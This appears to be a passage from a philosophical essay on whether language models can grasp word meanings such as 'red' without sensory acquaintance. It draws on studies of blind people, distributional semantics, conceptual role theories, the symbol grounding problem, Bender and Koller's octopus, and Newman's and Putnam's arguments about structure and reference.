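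In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison between people's ratings of about 4,442 words and those of four models, using the same 18 scales. The human ratings came from two published collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five covered actions with different parts of the body, such as the hands or mouth. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

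All four models agreed with people significantly less about the senses and bodily action than about the other matters. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as individual people agree with one another. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensory scales. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action, and all six involved GPT-4 rather than the text-only models.

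These ratings don't directly test whether a model understands colour words. The question about "red" would be how much people experience it by seeing, touching and so on, not how it looks or which colours resemble it. A blind person could answer correctly just by knowing that colours can only be seen. Low agreement therefore need not come from a lack of acquaintance. The models' trouble with bodily action suggests another explanation, since Xu and colleagues point out that people seldom write about which parts of their body they use for things. They also suggest that knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body, but their results can't show which explanation is right.

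### What images add

Training on images seems to help models match people's ratings of visual experience. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how far people experience things visually correlated with people's at only 0.27, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4. If images were responsible, GPT-4 should have gained most on the scales most closely related to sight. In the 2025 analysis, a scale's closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch ratings also improved, which makes sense because something that looks like fur usually feels like it.

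Some of these gains may have come from changes other than training on images, since OpenAI and Google have not said much about how the models in each pair differ. GPT-4's taste ratings also matched an individual person's about as well as another person's would, while GPT-3.5's did not. Training on images is unlikely to explain that improvement, because people's ratings for taste have almost no correlation with their ratings for sight. Gemini did not match individual people on any of the six senses, including sight, despite having trained on photographs and videos.

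GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, but newer ones also differ from people in how they use sensory and bodily knowledge. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. When asked for ratings, the models could recover the relevant sensory, emotional and social dimensions, but their own lists did not draw on them as people's did. The study also found features related to these dimensions inside two Gemma 3 models, using a method that separates a network's internal activity into distinct features. The models are a little like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them. The comparison is loose, though, because these experiments concerned abstract concepts, and an unprompted list may depend on how a model tends to write as much as on its concepts.

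### Which parts of understanding "red" need acquaintance?

Blind people understand what kind of property colour is, how colours resemble one another and why things have the colours they do, which shows that a person can learn much of what "red" means without seeing it. Language models trained only on text learn at least the resemblances. Blind people's knowledge of the colours of particular things is patchier, but nothing stops them from learning more.

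Blind people must also be acquainted with other sensory qualities. They know what it is for a sound to get louder or water to get warmer, and may rely on this when they learn that one red can be brighter than another. A text-only model may have no such experience. The studies of blind people are therefore good evidence that someone can understand colour words without having seen colours, but weaker evidence that a system could understand them without having experienced anything.

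Even applying "red" to red things may not require acquaintance with the colour. A blind person can sort shirts using a phone that names colours aloud, and a model connected to a camera can tell a red shirt from a green one. Sighted people also differ in how they see colour. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that around 8% of men of European descent are red-green colour blind. They confuse some colours and have never seen others as most people do, yet they learn to name colours and usually talk about them without difficulty. If understanding "red" required acquaintance with red as most people see it, none of these men would understand a word they use every day.

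Knowing how red looks does need acquaintance, and Mary gains this knowledge when she leaves her room. The two replies to Jackson have different implications for whether a model with a camera could gain it too. If knowing how red looks is only the ability to recognise, imagine and remember it, a model that could do all three would know how red looks, and one that could recognise red shirts would have part of that ability. If it is acquaintance, a model could sort shirts perfectly and still not know how red looks, like Mary before her release.

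## Meaning as a word's relations to other words

People and language models can both learn from words alone that red is closer to orange than to green. James would have called this knowledge-about. He writes in the *Principles* that "knowledge about a thing is knowledge of its relations," whereas acquaintance is limited to the bare impression it makes. If understanding a word requires only knowledge of relations, a person who has never seen blue could understand "blue" by knowing enough about how blue relates to other things.

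James thought that people do much of their thinking without calling up what their words stand for. A friend of his could not picture his own breakfast table, but knew that it seated four and had a white cloth, a coffee-pot and some radishes on it. James asked why words aren't as good a material to think in, if "coffee" and "eggs" lead a man to speak to his cook and pay his bills just as memories of their taste would. Since the friend had presumably tasted coffee, the example suggests that people can think without images, but not that they could learn the words without the experiences. James also said that, taken out of context, "table" calls up sensory images, whereas the meaning of "fallacy" consists of the other words it calls up.

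### Conceptual role

James wrote about relations among things, and conceptual role semantics turns a similar idea into a theory of meaning. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines it as the view that the meaning of a representation, such as a word or a thought, is its role in the cognitive life of whoever has it, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s, and illustrates it with "and". A symbol in someone's mind means "and" if accepting P and accepting Q leads them to accept "P and Q", and accepting "P and Q" leads them to accept each part. It is hard to think what else a person would need to understand the word.

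A role in this sense includes what people would do as well as what they do. Most speakers are never asked whether a scarf that is red all over could also be green all over, but they would say no, and this is part of the role "red" has for them. Some effects of a thought are not part of its role. If happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, for example, that has no bearing on what the thoughts mean (Block 1998).

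It matters which relations make up a word's role. "Red" has an inferential relation to "coloured", because if a scarf is red, it follows that it is coloured. "Red" also has a statistical relation to "rose", because the two words tend to occur near each other in what people say and write. But roses can be white, and "red" would mean the same in a country without roses.

The statistical relations between words often differ from the inferential ones. People hardly ever write that a red scarf is coloured, because it obviously follows from the scarf being red. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same places, such as before "water", "weather" and "tea", but calling a cup of tea hot rules out calling it cold. A language model learns from the statistics of text. If meaning is a matter of inferential role, the model has to learn the inferential relations from the statistical ones.

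### Campbell's explanation of how words become linked

George Campbell, a Scottish minister and philosopher, explained in 1776 why the words of a language become connected in much the same way as the things they stand for. He was trying to understand why nonsense so often goes unnoticed, and James quotes his answer at length.

Campbell describes three ways in which words become connected. People who experience two things together associate their ideas of them. Since they also associate each idea with its word, they come to associate the words. Someone who has burnt their tongue on tea, for example, will link "tea" with "hot". People also mention related things together when they tell one another about the world, so the words for those things become linked by appearing together. Finally, languages express similar relations in similar ways, through word endings, word order and small connecting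 words, so the structure of a sentence reflects how the things it describes are related.

A system that has only text can't link "tea" to other words through experience of tea, but the text it reads reflects both what people tend to mention and the regularities of grammar. This record is uneven because people mention what seems worth mentioning. For example, a newspaper is more likely to report that a man bit a dog than that a dog has four legs.

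### Counting a word's neighbours

In the 1950s linguists developed a method from the observation that related words often occur together. According to the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) credits its first scientific development to the American linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, who held that a description of a language in terms of distribution was "complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". In 1957 the English linguist J. R. Firth expressed the same idea when he said that one gets to know a word by the company it keeps.

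Suppose someone counts how often each of three words occurs near "drink", "hot" and "quarry" in a small collection of texts. The numbers here are invented.

| Word | near "drink" | near "hot" | near "quarry" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tea | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| coffee | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| granite | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

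cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For tea and coffee, the top line is 8×9 + 6×7 + 0×0 = 114. The lengths are √(8² + 6²) = 10 and √(9² + 7²) ≈ 11.40, so the similarity is 114/114.0, or about 1.00. For tea and granite, the top line is 6 and the lengths are 10 and about 8.06, so the similarity is about 0.07. The calculation places tea close to coffee and far from granite, although nobody entered the fact that tea is a drink.

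A typical set of word vectors might have 200 numbers for each of 200,000 words, which a program extracts from the contexts where the words appear. In one such set, GloVe, the words closest to "queen" include "princess", "king", "coronation" and "crown". Vectors can also complete analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". But a princess is the same sort of thing as a queen, while a coronation is something that happens to one, and a single number for closeness doesn't distinguish these relations or show which statements follow from others.

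A table of this kind also has only one row for each word, so the row for "quarry" has to mix two meanings, a pit where people cut stone and an animal they hunt. Current language models start with a general vector for each token and then revise it in context through a mechanism called attention, which Millière and Buckner describe. At each layer of the network, the model combines information from the other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more for the token in question. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, this lets the model link "it" to "class".

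A toy example shows how context changes the vector for "quarry". Its general vector is (0.5, 0.5), where the first number stands for stone and the second for hunting, and the vector for "hounds" is (0, 1). In "the hounds lost their quarry", a mixture of 60% "quarry" and 40% "hounds" gives (0.3, 0.7), which leans towards hunting. Mixing in "granite", at (1, 0), instead of "hounds" gives (0.7, 0.3), which leans towards stone. A real model transforms the vectors before mixing them, and does this many times in parallel and in succession.

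*What Large Language Models Know* argues that contextual vectors add no new kind of linguistic information, because they still come from the distribution of words. That seems right about the source of the information. But inference depends on particular sentences, and a model that revises its vectors can represent how the words in a particular sentence bear on each other, which a table of averages cannot do.

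### Texts with the content words removed

If grammar reflects relations among things, as Campbell thought, a text should still carry a good deal of information without its content words. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models passages in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words. One sentence read "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". By itself, this could be about a man eating a toasted bagel or buying a used book. Given the surrounding passage, which was also in nonsense, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

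Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, repeated this on a larger scale. Their program replaced the stem of each content word with an invented one but kept the ending, so that "walked" might become "clirsed". The same word got the same replacement throughout a passage. The program left punctuation, capitals, numerals, articles, pronouns, prepositions and most auxiliary verbs unchanged. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translated 150 altered passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. Lupyan and Yang scored each translation by turning it and the original into vectors and comparing them. The average similarity was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical. Unrelated texts of the same genre are also somewhat similar, so they compared each translation with a random passage from its genre too, which gave 0.43.

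The model may have scored well on some texts because it had seen them in training. It restored an excerpt from *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, and the novel was certainly in its training data. To test this, Lupyan and Yang matched nine passages from sources in the training data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The passages averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from familiarity, but the model clearly didn't need to have seen a text before to restore it well. It scored 0.92 on one student's essay and only 0.54 on a Wikipedia excerpt about the same subject.

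Removing more of the structure lowered the average further, to 0.50 without auxiliary verbs and prepositions and to 0.48 without capitals and numerals. Replacing every content word with the same word, "BLANK", made no difference to the average, although it hid which words were repeated and left some texts completely unrecoverable. From one passage of blanks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly reconstructed that federal law takes priority over state law and that federal courts had stopped Massachusetts from enforcing a law about labels, but it identified the labels as being for cigarettes instead of hearing aids.

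Other mistakes were worse. Given just one sentence, about an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture, a model produced a woman pacing about a small room. Given more of the story, it produced a young person playing by a path. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, but the translation still had no horse or grass. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that middling scores don't distinguish translations that get the gist right from those that get only some details right, and their average of 0.59 is middling. Base models, which have had only pretraining, could not do the task at all, and only models trained to reason before answering did it well.

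People are much worse at this, but they can do some of it. In an earlier study by De Luca and Lupyan, adults went through a 600-word children's story once, with "stronk" in place of "cricket". When asked what a stronk was, 38% correctly chose "an insect", compared with none of those who weren't given the story.

The models had already learned English and a good deal about courts and chairs, and they used the remaining structure to work out which familiar situation would fit. But "zawk" had no earlier uses, so a model can't have found "chair" from the words that usually appear near "zawk". It had to use the word's place in a whole pattern of other words. Taken together, the relations in a text evidently narrow down a word's meaning much further than the broad categories that linguists had generally thought grammar could supply, such as an action that affects something.

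### Piantadosi and Hill's argument

Because text holds so much information about relations, it is more plausible that a model could acquire conceptual roles from it. Researchers disagree about the philosophical question of whether having those roles would amount to grasping meanings. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

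The best-known argument for this view comes from Piantadosi and Hill (2022). *Meaning without reference in large language models* answers critics who held that such models can't acquire meanings because nothing connects their words to objects. Piantadosi and Hill reply that most words don't get their meaning from reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. "Justice" has no obvious object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but both are meaningful. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to the stamps people have seen. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for posting very large packages, people would still recognise them as stamps.

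All these stamps are, roughly, things people buy and attach to letters to have the letters delivered. So Piantadosi and Hill locate the meaning of "postage stamp" in its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". This explains why the meaning adjusts when one of the linked concepts changes. Once credit cards became a way to pay, everyone could see that they could buy stamps with one. Following Block, Piantadosi and Hill make the same point about physics. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them separately. Most people could say little more about what these terms ultimately refer to, but their thoughts about force still have meaning.

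Piantadosi and Hill also argue that a model could learn how people's concepts are related from what people write. Concepts guide writing, so writing is evidence of those relations, much as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. Text leaves out most of what goes on in a person's mind, but this doesn't necessarily defeat the argument. Mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a long series of measurements of just one. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that what a model means by its words depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which nobody can determine from its training data or its design.

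Their conclusion is more moderate than the slogan "meaning without reference" suggests. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, and claim only that models have captured important aspects of meaning. The stamp example supports this view better than a stronger one. It shows that no particular look or material is essential to a stamp. But "payment" and "letter" may get part of their meaning from what people do when they pay for something or hand over a letter.

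### Do two speakers ever mean the same?

If a word's meaning is its whole role, any change to the role changes the meaning. Someone who learns that tea contains caffeine would then mean something new by "tea", and by "caffeine", "breakfast" and every other word connected with them. Since no two people believe exactly the same things, no two would mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they could disagree. This is a problem for holism, the view that the meaning of a sentence depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs.

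One solution is to count only a few of a word's links to other words as part of its meaning. Block calls this molecularism in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* and gives the example of "chase", which might mean *try to catch*. Two people could then share the meaning of "chase" whatever else they believed about dogs and cats. But we would have to explain why some links belong to the meaning and others are just beliefs, which seems easy for "chase" and much harder for "tea".

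Piantadosi and Hill accept that a word's role can change but deny that this matters much. When people discovered that water is H₂O, they added to their concept of water and even revised what the word refers to, but "water" was already meaningful before then. On this view, meanings can be more or less rich, and two people understand each other if a word's role is similar enough for both of them.

To measure that similarity by comparing two people's vectors for "tea", as the table compared tea with coffee, one has to assume that "drink" and "hot" mean the same to both of them, which holism calls into question. One can avoid this assumption by comparing patterns of distance. If tea is close to coffee and far from granite for both people, their concepts have the same layout, whatever the individual numbers stand for. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this second-order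 similarity and reports that models trained on different languages, or built to different designs, have very similar layouts. This is a good answer to the worry that no two systems could have similar concepts, but it leaves open whether a layout determines what the words are about.

### Correlations and commitments

Millière and Buckner raise a different doubt, about whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. A person who calls a scarf red is committed to its being coloured. If they then deny that it is coloured, they have made a mistake that others can point out. A model that gives "coloured" a high probability after "red" has made a prediction, and it isn't obvious that a prediction commits the model to anything.

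Søgaard argues that models have inferential semantics, meaning a grasp of how pieces of text relate to one another. To work out that someone who buys a car has bought a vehicle, a system has to represent cars as vehicles, and models are too small to have memorised every such inference separately. This is a reasonable case against pure memorisation, but Søgaard's standard for inferential semantics is low. A system meets it if it contains a broad and interpretable map of concepts. Søgaard allows that WordNet, a database of words and their relations, can be such a map, even though a database can record that cars are vehicles without inferring anything.

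A better test uses instructions whose meaning conflicts with the statistics of ordinary text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o and the base model Llama. The languages had rare or unheard-of features and the models saw no examples, so following the usual patterns of text would often produce the wrong answer. Each model tried each rule 50 times. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did, though familiar wording still strongly influenced their output. Zimmerman and colleagues present this as proof that some abstraction from meaning occurs, but don't claim that it equals human understanding.

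How far this answers Millière and Buckner depends on the version of the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* separates normative versions from naturalistic ones. If a role is only what a system does and would do, as in Block's definition, then a model that draws the right conclusions in unfamiliar cases has at least part of the role, and no further commitment is needed. If a role consists of what speakers *ought* to infer, the experiment leaves something out. Following a rule on request falls short of accepting a correction as a reason, which a child gradually comes to do. That difference remains even if the standards belong to the language and anyone can correct a model by them as they would correct a child.

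### Perception and action

Millière and Buckner think Block's original version of the theory makes the doubt about correlations especially pressing. In that version, conceptual roles connect sensory input to a person's actions, and inference is only the middle part. Sellars likewise included the steps from seeing something to describing it and from deciding to acting. The philosopher Gilbert Harman's version, reproduced in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, goes further and makes relations to things in the world, past and future, part of the role itself. By any of these standards, a text-only model has at most a fragment of the role of "red", since no patch of colour ever prompts it to use the word.

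Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a fragment of a word's role may still be substantial. A blind person lacks the part of the role of "red" that depends on sight, and nobody concludes that the word means nothing to them. But blind people have other senses, and they act on what they hear, for example by waiting at the kerb when told that the light is red. A text-only model has no senses and cannot act on what it reads in this way, so the comparison shows only that a role can survive losing some of its links to the world.

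The loss also matters more for some words than for others. The role of "and" lies almost entirely in inference, so a text-only model could have nearly all of it, while "red" and "sour" have important links to the senses. Many current systems are also no longer limited to text. A system that reads the address on a photographed envelope and buys the postage online connects the word "stamp" to something like perception and something like action.

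Connecting a camera therefore partly meets Block's demand, at least if a role can include perception without conscious experience. It may still not be enough for meaning, because Block questioned whether a conceptual role is a word's content or only one of the things that determine it.

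## Whether relations alone settle what words are about

A system that knew every relation among the words of a language might still not know which things are red. That depends on whether those relations determine what the words stand for. Three thought experiments suggest that they don't, and the mathematician Max Newman had already given a more exact argument for the same conclusion in 1928.

### A dictionary and a program without labels

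Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more Chinese characters, and the learner never reaches one they already understand. Harnad thinks learning Chinese this way would be difficult as a second language and impossible as a first. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from not much more, but they already spoke a language and knew a lot about the world.

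A dictionary is useful to someone who already knows some of the words in it. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress from one definition to the next stops once enough of the defining words are grounded in some other way, almost certainly through the ability to pick out what they stand for. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. Harnad's point is close to Russell's about descriptions, that some words must get their meaning without other words.

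According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules that depend on the symbols' shapes. He hoped neural networks could help by learning which features of sensory input distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, so that "horse" would be causally connected to horses. A text-only language model is a neural network, but it has no sensory input to connect its words to. Harnad also doubted that attaching a camera would be enough. He thought the hard part was picking out the right objects, and that an image in a camera doesn't mean the thing it shows until somebody interprets it.

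In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott worried about programs that seemed to understand because of the English words their programmers had put in them. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his complaint, revived by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, that calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" begs the question. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it does some part of understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* describes the same test for a program's knowledge. A program might store that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), and a programmer could replace all three labels to give G1071(G1072, G1073). Yudkowsky writes that the deleted English names "don't grow back", so nobody can tell whether the program's knowledge is about happiness or hamburgers.

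That is clearly right about a network with one link, but it's less clear for a network with billions. A language model never had McDermott's labels, since each token enters it as an arbitrary number, and it learns everything about "happiness" from the other numbers that appear around that one. GPT-5.1's translations of passages full of invented words also suggest that a pattern can restore a good deal of meaning, but the model already knew English, so it was like Harnad's second-language learner.

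### The octopus on the telegraph cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents the version of the problem that people most often apply to language models. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and understanding as working out the intent behind an expression. An intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form, such as marks on a page, cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents.

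In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

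Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a catapult. So if the octopus story is a prediction that a system trained on text will eventually fail in conversation, current models count against it. One reason they do better than the octopus is that they have read about bears, ropes and catapults at length, whereas the octopus has heard only two people chatting. Many models have also had training that goes beyond form in Bender and Koller's sense. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from reading-comprehension exercises, which show how one piece of text relates to another.

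Bender and Koller also use the octopus story to make a claim about reference, which good advice doesn't refute. They say the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects in front of it. A model that has only read about coconuts could describe one, but to pick one out it would need some way of connecting "brown", "round" and "hairy" to what was in front of it. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, objects that reference is only part of meaning and that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world. He credits language models with an indirect causal grounding and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense. But even if text mirrors the world, a reader has to know which features of the text correspond to which features of the world, and the octopus doesn't know this.

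Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned new words from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but weaker evidence about what can be learned from form alone, because television shows pictures along with the words and so gave the children much more than the octopus had.

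### Newman's objection

All three stories rely on the reader's sense that something is missing. Newman's argument, though it was about physics, shows what it is. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that people know only the structure of the physical world outside their experience. Someone who hears two notes of different pitch can infer that two different stimuli reached the ear, and that such stimuli form a series corresponding to the series of pitches, but can't infer what the stimuli are like in themselves. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) compares this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

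Newman first defines when two systems have the same structure. Let A be a collection of things with a relation R among them, and B another collection with a relation S. They have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners in B stand in S. He gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who do, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

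If each of four people knows exactly two of the others, a drawing of who knows whom is a ring. We can also make a ring of a spoon, the Moon, the Battle of Hastings and Otto von Bismarck, by stipulating a relation that holds between the spoon and the Moon, the Moon and the battle, the battle and Bismarck, and Bismarck and the spoon, and between no other pairs. This counts as a relation by Russell's definition, which requires only that some condition determine which things it holds between. We can do the same with any four things and any structure that four things could have.

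Russell claims that some relation, about which we know nothing else, gives the physical world a certain structure W. But any collection with the right number of members has some relation that gives it structure W. His claim therefore gives us no information beyond the existence and number of the things in the world. Newman accepts that structure can be informative when we already know which relation is in question. For example, it is informative to learn that acquaintance links four people in a ring, because it might not have.

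Russell accepted the point almost at once. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) reproduces his letter to Newman of April 1928, in which he admitted that the claim was "either false or trivial" and that he was ashamed not to have noticed. Russell added that he had never really meant it. He had always assumed that unperceived events could overlap in space and time with people's experiences, and that people can perceive this sort of overlap. Landini thinks this assumption left Russell's view largely intact, because it adds only that experiences have causes and that different experiences have different causes. The assumption may save a theory of physics in which nearly everything we know is structural, but it gives up the claim that everything we know is structural. Newman had said that some relation would have to be directly known, as James thought the most basic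 ones were.

The octopus has the same difficulty with words. If it listened long enough, it could learn that the words in the messages have a very intricate structure, and infer that some things, related in some way, share that structure. But by Newman's argument, this is true of both the contents of the islands and a sufficiently large collection of shells on the sea floor. Listening longer would teach the octopus a more intricate structure, but not which collection or relation the messages are about.

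### Putnam's permutations

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later applied a similar argument to language. Landini describes a version from 1977, which uses a theorem of logic about which collections of objects can make a consistent theory true. In 1981 Putnam published a simpler version that works by swapping objects, and it's easy to try on the islands.

Let "coconut" stand for the rope, "rope" for the bear and "bear" for the coconut. This change alone would make many true sentences false, such as "The coconut is round". So we also change "round" to apply to any object that has taken the place of a round one. The rope has taken the place of the coconut, which is round, so "The coconut is round" is true, although it is now about the rope. We change words for relations in the same way. "The bear is heavier than the coconut" is now about the coconut and the rope, and it is still true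 because we have changed "heavier" to match. If we do this consistently for every word, each sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference remains valid.

So an octopus that learned which of A and B's sentences were true still couldn't tell whether "coconut" stood for coconuts or ropes. This result is stronger than the one about the dictionary because a dictionary contains only definitions, while Putnam's argument applies to all truths about the world, as long as they are stated in words whose reference isn't already fixed.

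Most people object that the new "round" is absurd, and that nobody could mean *that* by the word. Merrill developed this into a reply in 1980, arguing that not every set of objects corresponds to a physical property, and that only physical properties and relations are eligible to be what a physical theory's words stand for. Putnam thought this begged the question, since "physical" is another word in the theory and he could reinterpret it with the rest. Landini calls the result a stalemate. I think Merrill is right that if some properties are more eligible than others, this is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on anyone's saying so. But the reply then relies on something besides the relations among words.

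### Matching three items to three colours

Newman and Putnam both rely on being free to choose the relation. If the relation is fixed, structure can settle much of what words are about.

Suppose three items, x, y and z, each stand for a different one of the colours red, orange and green. We don't know which is which, but we know how dissimilar the items are. If all three pairs of items are equally dissimilar, and so are all three pairs of colours, this doesn't help, because all 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the items to the colours preserve the dissimilarities.

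Now suppose the dissimilarities differ. Let x and y be 2 apart, y and z 3 apart, and x and z 4 apart. Let red and orange also be 2 apart, orange and green 3, and red and green 4. The table gives the dissimilarities between the colours that each matching assigns to the items. A matching preserves the structure only if its row reads 2, 3, 4.

| x, y, z matched to | x and y | y and z | x and z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
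| red, orange, green | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| red, green, orange | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| orange, red, green | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| orange, green, red | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| green, red, orange | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| green, orange, red | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Only the first matching fits the distances, so x is red, y is orange and z is green. Nobody had to show us a colour or tell us any item's name. More items usually mean more distances to match, which makes an accidental fit less likely. An asymmetrical structure can therefore let us recover deleted labels, which Yudkowsky's example with three labels might not lead one to expect.

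But we have assumed that the numbers in the table measure how different the colours look. We could instead compare the same three colours by the lengths of their English names. "Red" has three letters, "green" five and "orange" six, so the differences are 1 for orange and green, 2 for red and green, and 3 for red and orange. If we match the closest pair of items to the closest pair of colours, and so on up to the furthest, again only one matching fits. Now x is orange, y is green and z is red, so all three answers have changed. And if we hadn't known that the items stood for colours, they could just as well have stood for three villages 2, 3 and 4 miles apart.

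We could identify the items from the structure only because we already knew that they were colours and that the relation was similarity in colour. Newman's objection is about how anyone could know that from structure.

### Matching whole systems

Researchers have tried the same kind of matching on a much larger scale. They take two systems that developed separately, hide which item in one corresponds to which in the other, and test whether the pattern of distances is enough to recover the pairs.

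Translation was an early case. Word vectors are often arranged similarly enough across languages that a computer can line up two sets, made from separate texts, and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only syntax or the relations between pieces of text. Bender and Koller had already accepted that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if translation systems built without translated examples became as accurate as those trained on them, but they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

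I find their answer more convincing than it may look, and Harnad's dictionary helps explain why. Suppose the learner also gets an English-English dictionary and works out how the two line up. If the learner speaks English, they can now find out what the Chinese words mean. If they speak neither, they just have two dictionaries that define words only through other words. Aligning two systems can pass on a connection to the world that one of them already has, but it doesn't create one.

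*Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems* (Roads and Love, 2020) compared the similarities among concepts in text with those in photographs, counting two concepts as similar if they appeared in similar contexts. When concepts from the text were matched with concepts from the photographs, the two patterns of similarity tended to agree better the more pairs were correct, and the correct matching became easier to distinguish as the number of concepts grew. But measuring how well a matching fits is different from finding the correct one, and even 20 concepts allow about 2.4 billion billion matchings. People had also labelled the objects in the photographs, so the scenes were already divided into the kinds of thing that English has words for.

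Kawakita and colleagues (2024) searched for the matching itself, using people's and models' judgements of how similar 93 colours are. Their method pairs the colours so that the two sets of dissimilarities agree as closely as possible, without using any information about which colours correspond. The judgements of people with typical colour vision lined up very well with GPT-4's and less well with GPT-3.5's. This is the three-colour example on a realistic scale, and it has the same limitation, because the researchers had asked both people and models about the similarity of colours. The models also received the colours as numerical codes specifying how much red, green and blue light each contains, so the prompts already contained some of the structure.

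The highest match rates come from comparing text with text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) worked with embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to whole passages. They trained a network to convert one model's embeddings into another's, without showing it any passage in both forms. In the best cases, the converted vectors reached a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings, and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake. But both models learned from human writing, so this doesn't show that the layout they share reflects the world rather than just what people write.

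In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that as models improve, their internal representations converge, even between models of text and models of images, because both kinds of data come from the same reality. One of their tests uses pictures with captions. It checks whether the pictures closest to a given picture in an image model have the captions closest to its caption in a language model. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the score reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues asked whether this means strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain. They also acknowledged that pictures and words carry partly different information, and that researchers may make models alike by building them in similar ways and with human abilities in mind. The score is better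 evidence that the models share some structure than that they are converging on a single representation of reality.

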